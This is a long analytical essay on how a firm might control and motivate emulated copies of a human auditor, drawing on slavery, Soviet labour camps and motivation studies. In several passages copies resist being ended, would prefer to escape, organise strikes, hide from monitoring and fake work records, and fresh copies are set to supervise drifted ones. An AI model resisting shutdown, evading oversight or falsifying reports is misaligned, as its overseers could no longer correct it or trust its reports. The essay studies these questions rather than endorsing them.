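The firm could try to preserve some of the learning by having each copy leave notes for the next. If each day's notes took five minutes to read, the copy on day 97 would need its entire eight-hour day to read the notes from the previous 96 days. A copy that found out about the five o'clock reset could also mention it in the notes.

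Shulman's option of saving a new state works better. Suppose the firm lets a copy learn for 100 days, after which it would produce 2 units a day, and then saves it at its peak. If being at its peak again raises output by half, fresh copies from the new state produce 3 units a day.

| Method | Days 1–100 | Days 101–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every evening to the original peak state | 150 | 150 | 300 |
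| Keep one copy running | 149.5 | 249.5 | 399 |
| Let one copy learn for 100 days, then reset every evening to its new peak state | 149.5 | 300 | 449.5 |

The firm gains even more if it starts two hundred auditors from the new state. Bostrom describes a special learning track on which trainees run continuously for years, with time for rest and sleep, while coaches and evaluators help them improve. The best trainees then become templates for millions of fresh copies a day.

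But the new state also contains anything that weakened the learner's loyalty during those 100 days. Unless the firm can edit the copy precisely, it can't remove a grudge and keep the knowledge of tax law, so it can only test the new state and reject it if it finds a grudge. If the firm repeats this 36 times, every copy will start with nearly ten years of experience and possible drift, even though the working copies never run for more than a day. Comparing each state only with the previous one could miss a slow change.

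*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about newly designed AI systems, and it warns that some of its methods would be seriously unethical if applied to human minds. It accepts that constant resets are incompatible with competence, and suggests that systems with less experience should supervise those with more. A copy from Ana's original state could review everything that a ten-year copy signs, and would probably notice if the ten-year copy approved something outrageous. But if the ten-year copy distrusts a client that the fresh one trusts, it may have drifted or it may have learned something about the client.

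*AGI and Lock-in* also suggests letting many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote, which would remove drift that is effectively random. Voting wouldn't help if years of auditing had the same effect on every copy of Ana.

### Whether the copy accepts its ending

If the firm resets a copy to the same state every evening, the copy's values have at most a day to drift. But the reset also restores any tendency to object that was in the saved state. Suppose the firm tells Ana's copy at ten to five on Monday that the copy is about to end, and the copy begs to continue. Tuesday's copy will probably do the same. After a hundred days, the firm has completed a hundred audits and heard a hundred objections, and the last copy is no more willing to end than the first.

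Shulman's definition of a superorganism includes willingness, but an owner can use the same procedure on unwilling copies. Shulman writes that self-concerned copies would prefer to escape. Ana's copy would need the firm's computer to escape, so the fact that it hasn't is weak evidence of what it wants.

A copy might also go along with being ended because it hasn't had time to think it over. Like Alexander's copies, who remember constant holidays, the typical short-lived worker in Bostrom's account starts the day in a good mood. He remembers finishing top of his class and has just heard a rousing speech. He is eager to start work, and the thought of dying that evening doesn't trouble him much, because owners wouldn't have selected anyone with "death neuroses". He may really accept it, but he has only one working day to reconsider, and people can take weeks to realise that they have made a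 bad bargain.

To find out whether its copies would choose to end, the firm could tell some of them in the morning that they will be ended that day, and offer them a real choice between ending and continuing to run without having to work. It would need to ask again just before five, when each copy faces its own imminent end, and keep running those that chose to continue. The firm has little reason to pay for this, since it can delete the copies whatever they choose.

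A copy that accepted its ending might still disobey the firm. Shulman thinks copies of one loyal saved state could staff a police force that upholds a liberal democracy or a totalitarian state, depending on their aims. If Ana's copies were devoted to each other and not to the firm, they could organise a strike without worrying about how many of them the firm deleted. An owner who relies on threats might therefore prefer copies that are afraid of being deleted.

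## Historical evidence from people whose lives were set by others

Slaveholders and camp commandants also relied on threats, and they learned much about what threats can and can't achieve. Historians and economists have studied how they got work out of people who couldn't leave, what they offered besides punishment, and how those people responded. Slaveholders and camp officials kept most of the records, so the evidence is better on what enslaved people and prisoners did than on what they wanted.

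### Pain for effort, rewards for care

Some slaveholders drove people with the whip, while others let them earn money and eventually freed them. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, attributes the difference to the kind of work. Hauling ore mostly takes effort, which an overseer can easily check, and people who fear pain exert themselves more. Tending a vine mostly takes care, and the arousal caused by fear and anger helps with physical tasks but not with mental ones. A resentful worker can also do damage that nobody notices until later. On this account, a slaveholder who wanted the most output would use pain and close supervision where the work needed effort, and rewards where it needed care.

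Fenoaltea tests this against histories of slavery and forced labour from antiquity to the nineteenth century.

| Work | What it mostly needed | How owners treated the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying and grinding ore at Potosí, in the Andes | Effort | They used forced labour, while the skilled men who cut the ore were free |
| Washing gold from gravel in the Chocó, Colombia | Care | They freed unusually many people |
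| Plantation crops in the American South | Effort | They drove people in gangs and freed very few |
| Vines and olives in Roman Italy | Care | They were apparently milder, and freed people seem to have been numerous in the countryside |
| Crafts, trades and household service | Care | They offered earnings and favours, and freedom more often than in the fields |

The amount of damage a worker could do also varied. In a Roman vineyard, the planting and other improvements that one worker looked after cost about five times the worker's own price. Even if each worker had four dependents, the improvements cost about one worker's price per person. On an American plantation, the buildings, animals and tools that a vengeful worker could ruin were worth about $200 per enslaved person, a quarter of the average price of an enslaved person. American owners freed about 0.06% of the people they held each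 year in the 1850s. A rough estimate from Roman tax receipts gives a rate nearly ten times as high. Rowing is a weaker example of simple work than Hanson suggests, because the better-designed galleys needed skilled oarsmen.

By this reasoning, the firm has two reasons to reward Ana's copies rather than use pain. Auditing needs care, and frightened people think badly. Pain would also lose the firm the copies' good will, but a reset removes this second reason. Fenoaltea suggests that owners of established estates might have hired outside gangs for the heavy digging to avoid losing their own workers' good will. The firm can instead terrify a copy into finishing a rush job on Monday and start Tuesday from a saved copy that remembers none of it. The owner's self-interest would therefore protect a copy of Ana less than it protected a Roman vine-dresser.

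The Roman evidence comes largely from farming manuals that landowners wrote for each other. One of these landowners, Columella, recommends an overseer who can manage people without cruelty, and a bed in the infirmary even for those who are only pretending to be ill. His advice is evidence of what a landowner thought worked, but we have no manuals written by the people who were managed this way.

Even fairly recent evidence of good treatment can be weaker than it looks. An earlier economist had cited two American planters who let field workers buy their freedom. Fenoaltea found that both were almost certainly the same man, John McDonogh, who ran a brickyard and a building firm with highly skilled craftsmen. McDonogh also turned down $5,000 for a man he would let buy his own freedom for $600, so he was probably generous as well as businesslike.

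### Counting whippings

Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974) challenged the view that slavery was unprofitable and its workers inferior. They calculated that southern farms with enslaved workers were 28% more efficient than those without. They also argued that planters relied heavily on rewards, such as cash, time off and plots of land, and less on the whip than people had supposed.

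Much of the dispute over punishment concerned one diary. Bennet Barrow, who owned a cotton plantation in Louisiana, noted 160 whippings over 23 months in 1840 and 1841. Fogel and Engerman reported an average of 0.7 whippings per field hand per year. As San José State University explains in an account of the dispute, they took the size of the workforce, about 120, from an inventory of Barrow's estate after he died in 1854, when he owned more people. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a teaching text, gives 77 field workers at the time of the diary. The two calculations are

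160 ÷ 120 × 12/23 ≈ 0.7 whippings a year, and

160 ÷ 77 × 12/23 ≈ 1.1 whippings a year.

The average rate of whipping is a poor measure of how much whipping affected people. Barrow had somebody whipped every four and a half days, and 60 of the 77 field workers were whipped at least once. Those who weren't whipped still knew about it. Bert Strong, whom Macmillan quotes from testimony by formerly enslaved people, was never whipped himself but remembered hearing people on other farms "hollering when they get beat." If a threat always works, it never has to be carried out, so a low rate of punishment can mean either that people worked willingly or that they were very frightened. Likewise, if the firm's logs showed that it hurt only one copy of Ana in a thousand, the other 999 might be content, or they might have heard about the one and be afraid.

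A single diary also can't represent the whole South. *Slavery in a New Light*, a review of the book, questions whether Barrow was a typical planter. Because Barrow wrote the diary, it records what he did to people but not what they thought of him.

According to its publisher's summary, Gutman's *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (2003), a reissue of his 1970s critique, attacks the claim that slavery succeeded largely through the "willing cooperation" of the enslaved. Fogel and Engerman's own explanation of slavery's efficiency is hard to reconcile with that claim. The Economic Historian's *Slavery, Power and Cliometrics* (2020) recounts that they attributed the efficiency to gang labour, in which everyone works at a pace set from above. They thought free workers would have refused to do this work, so one of the main advantages of owning people was being able to force them to do it.

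People's choices after emancipation are unusually clear evidence of what they had wanted. Gang labour on cotton plantations largely gave way to sharecropping, in which a family farms its own plot for a share of the crop, with far less supervision. Many of the same people had worked efficiently in gangs for years. Ana's copies could likewise be very good at working under an arrangement they would abandon within a week if allowed to, and their output would look the same as if they wanted to stay.

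### Whether control changed people's character

Sharecropping suggests that enslaved people kept wants their owners couldn't see. Stanley Elkins argued the opposite in *Slavery* (1959). He compared the plantation to a Nazi concentration camp and claimed that total control had reduced adults to childlike dependence on their masters. He called this character "Sambo", after an old racist caricature. If he was right, an owner of copies wouldn't have to search for docile people to copy, because owning the copies would make them docile.

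Historians already had evidence against Elkins's thesis. *Sambo Thesis Revisited*, a history of the stereotype, describes how Kenneth Stampp had documented widespread resistance three years earlier, which according to Digital History's *Historiographical Essay on Slavery* included breaking tools, running away and violence. The New York Review of Books reports that many liberal historians in the late 1950s, both black and white, nevertheless found the thesis appealing because they thought stressing the harm done to enslaved people was the best reply to claims that they were naturally inferior. That appeal isn't evidence for the thesis. Elkins had no data on the personalities of enslaved people, and the white southerners who had described them as contented children had an interest in believing it.

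John Blassingame's *The Slave Community* (1972) draws on the autobiographies of people who had escaped slavery or gained their freedom. He found a great variety of personalities. Some people were docile, but they were a minority and mostly worked in the master's house. Others rebelled openly. Still others worked faithfully as long as the master treated them decently, but wouldn't let anyone drive them beyond their own pace. Blassingame also rejected the comparison with concentration camps, because the camps existed largely to kill people, while planters wanted to exploit them alive. In the quarters, enslaved people had families, religion and friends, so the master's opinion of them was never the only one they heard.

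This evidence is much better than Elkins's, though it has gaps. Most of the autobiographers were men who had escaped, and people broken by slavery were less likely to escape and write a book. In the 1930s, federal interviewers recorded the accounts of more than 2,000 elderly survivors, including many women. But most of these survivors had been children when slavery ended, and most of the interviewers were white southerners, whom elderly black people in the South had good reason not to offend.

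Market prices are also evidence against Elkins. Hanson looked for data on docility in this literature and found none, but reports that buyers in the South paid more for people whom the seller guaranteed not to run away. Buyers would have had little reason to pay for that guarantee if plantation life reliably made people docile.

### Compliance on the surface

A master could mistake a person's obedience for their character because he rarely saw anyone who was free to disobey. The political scientist James C. Scott studied how outward obedience differed from private attitudes in a Malaysian village where he lived from 1978 to 1980. Poor villagers deferred to richer farmers in person but mocked them among themselves. They also worked slowly, pilfered grain and pretended not to understand instructions. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott calls what people say in front of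 the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say when the powerful cannot hear them the "hidden transcript". He extends the idea to slavery, serfdom and caste, using histories, memoirs and novels.

Scott also separates believing that an arrangement is just from believing that it can't be changed. Someone who holds only the second belief may follow every rule for thirty years and then stop on the day the rules look breakable. The firm would have trouble telling which belief a copy of Ana held, because an auditor with either belief would arrive on time.

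Scott's idea is easy to abuse. If open defiance shows that people are discontented, and deference shows that they are hiding it, then nothing could ever show that they are content. The idea needs support from evidence that the powerful didn't control, such as songs, private letters, or what people did once the master had gone. Scott used the villagers' private conversation, and Blassingame used autobiographies.

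Scott accepts that people may come to believe the public version if they are under constant watch and have nowhere to talk in private, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps, but he thinks this is very rare. It might be normal for copies, because the firm can read every message they exchange and run each copy alone. Enslaved people kept their own view of their lives partly because they could talk to each other about it at night, so the historical evidence against Elkins is less reassuring about copies than it first seems.

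### Bread, wages and shorter sentences

Norilsk, a Soviet mining camp in the Arctic, held about 92,000 prisoners at its peak. Borodkin and Ertz's *Coercion versus Motivation* compares the camp's archives with survivors' memoirs. The administrators could stop a prisoner's letters for six months, isolate him for twenty days or cut his rations. They had to be careful with rations, because a hungry prisoner produced even less. Prisoners who beat their targets got better food, boots, and a bed in better quarters. The administrators often rewarded or punished a whole brigade, so each prisoner's output affected what the others ate.

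Prisoners responded with *tufta*, or faked work. John Welsh, in *Labor History*, regards it as a form of resistance that developed in response to the camps' auditing methods. Where administrators fed prisoners according to recorded output, prisoners put their ingenuity into faking the record. Ana's copies are auditors, so they would presumably be very good at this.

The most valuable reward a camp commandant could offer was a shorter sentence. *Trading Effort for Freedom* (Ertz 2003) uses archival records to trace the workday credit system, under which a prisoner who earned one day's credit for every working day could cut his sentence by nearly half. Lavrenty Beria, the security police chief, abolished credits in 1939 because the best workers were leaving early. After the war, camp officials complained that the remaining incentives were "utterly insufficient". When credits came back at a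 few construction sites, officials reported that the share of prisoners producing more than 125% of their target doubled, to over half. Ertz warns that there is little broad evidence of how well credits worked, and some of the improvement may have been *tufta* (faked output). But officials kept asking for credits even though they could already starve and isolate prisoners, which suggests that they didn't find punishment enough.

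Norilsk introduced credits and regular wages in 1950. By 1952 the average prisoner was credited with about 225 roubles a month in cash, roughly 15% of what civilians earned in comparable jobs, and an inspector wrote that wages were a major incentive for most prisoners. Former prisoners were more sceptical in their memoirs, at least about earlier years. One recalled that before 1945 wages were recorded in the books but the managers kept the money. Another, the engineer A. A. Gayevsky, proposed an improvement in 1942 that saved 185,100 roubles. The camp paid him 100 roubles and let him eat the engineers' meals, which seem to have meant more to him than the money.

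It isn't always clear which of these offers were rewards. In 1937 the managers of Norilsk wanted to spend less on bonuses, so they took 400 grams of bread out of the basic ration and gave it back as "bonus bread" to prisoners who exceeded their targets. To a prisoner, this was a threat of hunger presented as a reward. An owner who controls everything a copy has can do the same with any comfort. The firm can truthfully say that it motivates Ana's copies with free time even if it took away their evenings and made them earn those evenings back.

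Norilsk was an unusual camp because it was a high priority for the state and doctors picked relatively healthy prisoners for it. In 1942 and 1943 about 5.5% of its prisoners died each year, compared with 25% across the camps. But Borodkin and Ertz (2005), in *Forced Labour and the Need for Motivation*, found the same mixture of force and material rewards in the wider camp system. Sokolov, in *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, describes a similar mixture in Soviet factories, where neither force nor reward ever completely replaced the other. The main people missing from all these studies are those who died and the ordinary convicts, who wrote fewer memoirs than the political prisoners.

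To motivate people, a threat also has to depend on what they do. VoxEU's *Stalin's no-shirking condition* argues that coercion may have helped to discipline Soviet workers, but that random terror made it harder to get people to work. Someone who expects to be arrested whatever he does has no reason to work harder. If the firm reset every copy at five o'clock, it couldn't motivate a lazy copy by threatening to delete it, because the hard-working copies would be deleted too.

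### Prison laboratories

Copies of Ana would do skilled work, so the closest Soviet comparison is the *sharashka*, a secret laboratory where imprisoned scientists and engineers worked for the state. According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, the government distrusted specialists who had trained before the revolution but needed their experience, so it accused them of sabotage and put them to work in custody. Some of the work was excellent. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his fellow prisoners produced the Tu-2, a successful bomber, and the government released him in 1941.

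Caplan's example of Stalin's nuclear scientists suggests that fear is a good way to get difficult work done. The Soviet prison laboratories offer only ambiguous support for this, because the prisoners had many reasons to work besides fear. They had food, heating, colleagues they respected and problems worth solving. During the war many wanted to help defeat Hitler, and some could hope for release. The alternative was an ordinary camp, where one prisoner in four died in a bad year. Historians can't determine how much each of these contributed to the Tu-2, a bomber designed by prisoners in one of the laboratories.

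A place in a prison laboratory didn't persuade every prisoner to cooperate. In Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novel about such a laboratory, *In the First Circle*, the hero turns down a comfortable post in cryptography, and the authorities send him back to the camps. The book is fiction, but Solzhenitsyn had been a prisoner in one of these laboratories and knew people who faced such choices. The camps also wasted much of their prisoners' skill. In 1940 Beria complained that Norilsk was using only 623 of its 1,200 specialists in their own fields.

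### Adapting to a total institution

Slaveholders and camp officials wanted work from the people they controlled, but the sociologist Erving Goffman studied places where control itself shapes people, whatever its purpose. His *Asylums* (1961) defines a total institution as a place where many people in the same situation live and work together, cut off from the outside for a long time, under a single authority that schedules their day. Prisons, mental hospitals, barracks and monasteries are examples. People normally sleep, work and relax in different places with different company. Goffman thinks their sense of who they are depends on such arrangements, and that newcomers to a total institution begin to lose that sense on the day they are admitted.

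Goffman describes several ways inmates adapt. Some withdraw from everything around them. Some openly refuse to cooperate, though often only for a while. Some settle in and build a tolerable life out of what the place provides. Some accept the staff's view of them and try to be perfect inmates. Most do a bit of each as the situation requires, mainly to stay out of trouble. The last three groups would all look calm and cooperative to a manager, but only the would-be perfect inmates have adopted his view.

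Inmates also find ways around the rules, and Goffman calls these secondary adjustments. In the hospital he studied, patients had "free places" where the staff rarely looked, and some went there just to be left alone. Patients also controlled how they appeared to the staff. In an earlier book, he mentions sympathetic patients who put on odd symptoms to avoid disappointing student nurses. He quotes a psychiatrist who found that patients often got out because they had learned not to show their delusions.

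Goffman gathered this evidence over a year at St Elizabeths, a federal hospital in Washington with more than 7,000 patients. In a preface quoted in Preserved Stories' *In Asylums (1961) Goffman analyzes the inner workings of total institutions*, he says he posed as an assistant to the athletic director, spent his days with patients, avoided the staff socially and didn't sleep on the wards. He took no measurements and had no comparison group, and he deliberately sided with the patients because psychiatrists had written nearly everything else about them. Readers still get the patients' views secondhand. Later historians think he overlooked projects that patients had started themselves and found rewarding.

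Goffman's observations have held up better than his explanation of them. *Asylums revisited*, a study of St Elizabeths twenty years later, found patients who had become used to the institution and patients who worked around it. It questioned whether becoming used to the institution necessarily led to working around it, and suggested that institutional life might suit some people. Jordan's *Institutional (e.g. prison) settings and mental health* cites prison research that describes adaptation as something inmates have to invent or learn, one tactic at a time.

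A copy that the firm resets every evening would never get far in learning an experienced worker's tricks, because it starts each day with a newcomer's shock and no memory of the day before. If it discovers that nobody checks the archive folder, it loses that discovery at the next reset. The firm remembers what earlier copies did, and since sibling copies think alike, it will probably find the next one hiding in the same folder.

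### What copies would lack

Family gave enslaved people something to live for, but it also gave their owners a way to control them. A planter could threaten to sell someone's child, and many people who might have escaped stayed because they couldn't take their children along. Ana's children are at home with Ana. The firm can't sell them, and they and her copy can't comfort each other. The firm can only offer the copy money for the children or news of them, and the copy can't check whether either is real. Unlike a planter, the firm would therefore need the copy's trust to control it this way.

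An owner would also find it harder to motivate a copy with the hope of release. Prisoners who worked for credits had seen others leave, even though some at Norilsk learned just before their release that they would serve a second term. Ana's copy has never seen another copy leave and might not know what leaving would mean. Unless someone else agreed to run it, a "freed" copy would only move to another virtual room on the same computer. Release seems to have been the most effective promise in the camps, and Roman masters used it to get careful work, but it might mean nothing to a copy without laws or other owners to back it.

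A copy that runs faster than a human could be subjected to conditions like those in the camps in much less time. Prisoners at Norilsk worked an average of 349 days in 1942. A manager leaving the office for the night could set the same schedule for a copy running at a thousand times human speed, without intending any cruelty, and by morning the copy would have worked it for more than a year.

Most of our evidence about what people under such control wanted comes from those who got out of it. Fugitives wrote autobiographies, prisoners wrote memoirs, and freed families stopped working in gangs. The firm's copies would have no later life in which to do these things. The firm would have a complete record of what they did at work, but nobody could compare it with evidence from outside the firm's control unless an outsider could run a copy and ask what it wanted.

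## Studies of motivation under outside control and of lasting change in values

The camp archives can't show what control alone does to someone's willingness to work, because the prisoners were also hungry, cold and afraid. An experimenter can change one thing at a time, but has to keep the control mild because the participants are volunteers who can leave. Studies that follow people for years record real changes in their lives, but nobody assigned those changes at random.

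### The cost of imposing a minimum

Suppose the firm is deciding whether to tell Ana's copy to check at least forty invoices a day. If the copy is purely selfish, it will check forty when told to and none otherwise, so the firm should impose the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this reasoning on Swiss students in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent had 120 units of money and decided how many to give to a principal, who received two units for each one given. The principal could first impose a minimum gift or leave the agent free. Agents said how much they would give with the minimum and without it.

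| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when left free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when a minimum was imposed on them. The low minimum halved the average gift. The highest minimum increased giving overall, because the extra amount it forced stingy agents to give was larger than the amount generous agents held back. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

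Other researchers have only partly replicated this result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, reran the version with the middle minimum and called the result an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, then ran the versions with the low and middle minimums four times with 476 participants. Agents did hold something back under control, but usually not enough to leave the principal worse off for using it.

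Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants the original questionnaire about how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces. The answers were much like those in the original study, even though the behaviour wasn't. To find out why, they ran the game with another 228 people, who got the same fee whatever anyone chose. In that version, resentment clearly outweighed the benefits of control. People seem to resist control more readily when resisting costs them nothing. If the firm asked Ana on Friday how she would react to a minimum, she might well predict more resistance than her copy would show on Monday.

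In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) studied control over a task that took some effort. Their 244 workers, nearly all students, dragged sliders to the exact midpoint for five rounds of 90 seconds, at about six cents a slider. A second participant earned the same amount for each slider the worker placed. Before each round, this participant could impose a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, and a worker who placed fewer would earn nothing. For about half the workers, an algorithm made this decision instead, and the workers weren't told that it chose at random.

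Workers placed about 2.4 more sliders when a human imposed the minimum than when a human left them free to work without one, on an average of about 28. The gain was 0.2 when the algorithm imposed it, indistinguishable from zero. How high the minimum was made no reliable difference.

These results are tentative. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's preregistered test, which used only the first round, found no effect. The difference between human and algorithm just missed the usual threshold for significance. Workers under a minimum did equally well whether a human or the algorithm imposed it. The difference came from workers left free, who placed about two fewer sliders for a human than for the algorithm. Human control may only have raised performance to the level workers would have reached with the algorithm in charge.

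Afterwards each worker could send some of a new sum to the same principal, who received triple the amount sent and could return part of it. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, although the average amount didn't fall reliably. The firm might therefore get a few more invoices out of Ana's copy but lose some of the trust that its promises depend on.

An owner could try to set a minimum amount of work without losing goodwill by having the copy's friendly manager attribute the minimum to head office. De Chiara and colleagues, in *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, found in a laboratory experiment that people react worse to control from their direct superior than from someone higher up.

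Closer monitoring might not help the firm much. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three recent meta-analyses and report that automated monitoring does not consistently improve performance but does increase stress. They also cite experiments in which people improved on whatever the employer measured and neglected the rest. For example, an auditor whose manager counts invoices can check more of them but think less about each.

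The slider workers finished in about forty minutes and left with an average of €9.10. A copy that can't leave might give in more easily because it has more to fear from refusing, or its resentment might build up because the arrangement never ends. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Pay and interest

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something for its own sake. According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, this motivation depends on people feeling that they act by their own choice, are good at what they do, and are connected to others. Under this theory, rewards can reduce intrinsic motivation by making an activity feel like someone else's idea.

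A typical experiment gives students an interesting puzzle and pays only some of them. The experimenter then leaves the room on a pretext and times how long each student keeps playing. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part reduced free play by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. With an effect of 0.40, the average rewarded student stops sooner than about two thirds of the unrewarded ones. Rewards reduced people's reported interest in the task by less than half as much, and praise increased it.

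Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce disputed this in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. They found harm mainly where the task was interesting and people expected a tangible reward that depended only loosely on how well they did. Rewards increased the time people chose to spend on dull tasks. The two sides largely disagreed about how to group the same experiments. Ana's copy has little interest in most invoices, so a reward could do little harm there, but it might reduce the copy's pleasure in tracking down a missing payment.

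The firm might never notice that loss of interest in the work. The experiments measure what people do once the reward has stopped and nobody seems to be watching, but an owner can keep the rewards coming and never has to give the copy free time. To measure the effect, the firm would have to stop the rewards, give the copy a free afternoon that seemed unsupervised, and see whether it chose to work on the accounts.

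*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 samples, with over 212,000 people from schools, workplaces and sport, to study how motivation relates to performance. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, though incentives were the better predictor of quantity. It also predicted performance less well when pay depended directly on results. Much of this evidence is correlational, and people may enjoy a job because they are good at it.

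Experiments in economics suggest that money is a rather weak motivator. In a meta-analysis of how financial incentives affect performance, the economist Zuzana Irsova and colleagues still found a weak effect in laboratory studies after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

Workplace research suggests that the firm could also offer the copy choices and explain its reasons. *Leader Autonomy Support in the Workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018) combined 83 samples with nearly 33,000 employees and found that staff whose managers did this worked more willingly. *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2021) found that enjoying the work was most closely related to wellbeing, while believing in its value was more closely related to performance. The copy might therefore audit well without enjoying it if it believed the audits mattered.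 Nearly all these studies are surveys, so the finding about managers may simply reflect contented employees rating their managers more kindly.

### Shocks that nothing can stop

The workers in the slider experiment could at least meet the minimum, but some dogs in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) could do nothing to stop the electric shocks they received. Eight dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received shocks of the same length, but their panel did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks. The next day, each dog went into a box where it could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs with the useless panel failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials, compared with one of the dogs that had received no shocks and none of those with the working panel.

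Both shocked groups had received the same shocks, so the difference between them had to come from whether the dogs could stop the shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs that couldn't stop them had learned that their actions had no effect, which became known as learned helplessness. In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (1974), Hiroto found something similar in students who had been unable to turn off a loud noise.

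Almost fifty years later, Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they argue that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that animals instead learn that they have control. In rats, long shocks activate a cluster of serotonin cells in the brainstem, which is enough to make the animal passive and anxious. If the rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When experimenters switched off that part of the cortex, rats that could stop the shocks became as passive as rats that couldn't. When they activated it, rats without any control kept trying to escape.

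If the original account were right, a copy of Ana in inescapable pain would give up only after learning that nothing helped. On the revised account, it would become passive by default if the emulation included those serotonin cells and their effects, which most current brain models leave out. Earlier experience of control protects rats against the effects of later shocks they can't stop. Ana has run her own life for decades, so her copy might hold out for some time, but nobody has measured how long that protection lasts in people.

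A passive copy wouldn't be much use to an auditing firm. Passivity here means giving up, which differs from docility because a docile accountant still finishes the accounts. The passivity can also wear off. In related experiments, a single session of inescapable shock made dogs worse at escaping shock a day later, but not after two days.

### How much people change over the years

Researchers measure how stable personality is by giving people the same questionnaire years apart and correlating the two sets of scores. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, combined 152 studies. Over an interval of nearly seven years, the correlation was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at thirty, and 0.74 between fifty and seventy. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, used 189 samples with about 178,000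 people and found that stability stopped rising much earlier, at around 25. Scores shift a little even when people haven't changed, so these figures understate how stable people are.

These correlations only measure whether people keep their places relative to each other. If every auditor became equally more suspicious, the correlation would still be perfect. Similarly, if years of auditing changed all of Ana's copies in the same way, the firm would see no difference between them.

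*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) found that personal values were also fairly stable in nearly 4,000 New Zealanders over three years. But most of those people presumably went on living much as before, so emigrants are a better comparison for a digital copy that starts life on a firm's computer.

Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011), in *Personal Values Before and After Migration*, questioned 145 people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants cared more about security and the welfare of all people, and less about achievement and power. A follow-up two years later, *Rebound Effect in Personal Values*, found that their values had partly returned to what they were before the move. Without a comparison group of people who stayed in Russia, it is hard to know how much of this was due to the move.

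In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi and colleagues (2014) compared police recruits, students and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new lives soon after those lives began, probably because they had chosen lives that suited them. The migrants, whose lives changed in the most ways, showed the clearest signs of adapting further. Ana's copy hasn't chosen its new life, and its life has changed in more ways than any migrant's. Both facts suggest its values would change more.

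The work itself might also affect how a copy thinks. Kohn and Schooler (1978), in *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility*, interviewed 687 American men in 1964 and again in 1974. Men with complex jobs became more flexible thinkers than men with simple jobs. The complexity of a man's job had about a quarter as much effect on his flexibility as how flexible he had been ten years earlier. The men weren't randomly assigned to jobs, although the analysis tried to allow for flexible thinkers moving into complex work. By this evidence, a copy that spends ten years matching receipts to invoices would become a somewhat less flexible thinker than one that spends them investigating fraud.

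Prisoners are the closest to copies in how little they decide for themselves, but the studies of them are small. *Reduced Self-Control after 3 Months of Imprisonment* (Meijers et al., 2018) tested 37 men in an Amsterdam jail twice, three months apart. The second time, they took more risks in a gambling task and were worse at paying attention, but the study had no comparison group outside the jail. *Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates* (Zamble, 1992) followed 25 Canadian prisoners for about seven years and found no general deterioration. Over time, the men became less distressed, kept more to themselves, and looked increasingly to life outside. Ana's copy could also keep to itself, but it has no release to look forward to.

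Prison may also change how people answer personality questionnaires. Eriksson and colleagues (2017), in *Personality Traits of Prisoners as Compared to General Populations*, found that Swedish prisoners scored higher than the general population on conscientiousness, which covers being orderly and dutiful. They suggest that the prisoners had adjusted to prison's demand for order. Orderliness under a prison's rules or an owner's control is weak evidence of how orderly a person or copy would be without that control.

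### Identical twins

Nobody has followed two people who began as the same adult. The closest comparison is identical twins, who start from one fertilised egg. Bouchard and colleagues (1990), in *Sources of Human Psychological Differences*, studied identical twins raised in different families. On one personality questionnaire, the twins' scores correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.49 for twins raised together, so sharing a home did not make their scores more alike.

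The study included few twins raised apart, and some had been in contact beforehand. Still, larger studies of ordinary twins also find that growing up in the same family does little to make their personalities more similar. Most of the remaining difference comes from experiences the twins don't share, chance, and measurement error. The firm therefore shouldn't assume that identical offices will keep sibling copies identical.

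Twins are a poor guide to how quickly copies would diverge, because they have been diverging since before birth and, unlike copies of the same person, have never had the same memories. *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) combined 24 studies with about 21,000 pairs of twins and other siblings. Genetic influences on personality were almost perfectly stable by adulthood. The effects of experience also became more lasting with age, though never as lasting as the genetic ones. Copies would start with the same genetic influences and the same effects of past experience.

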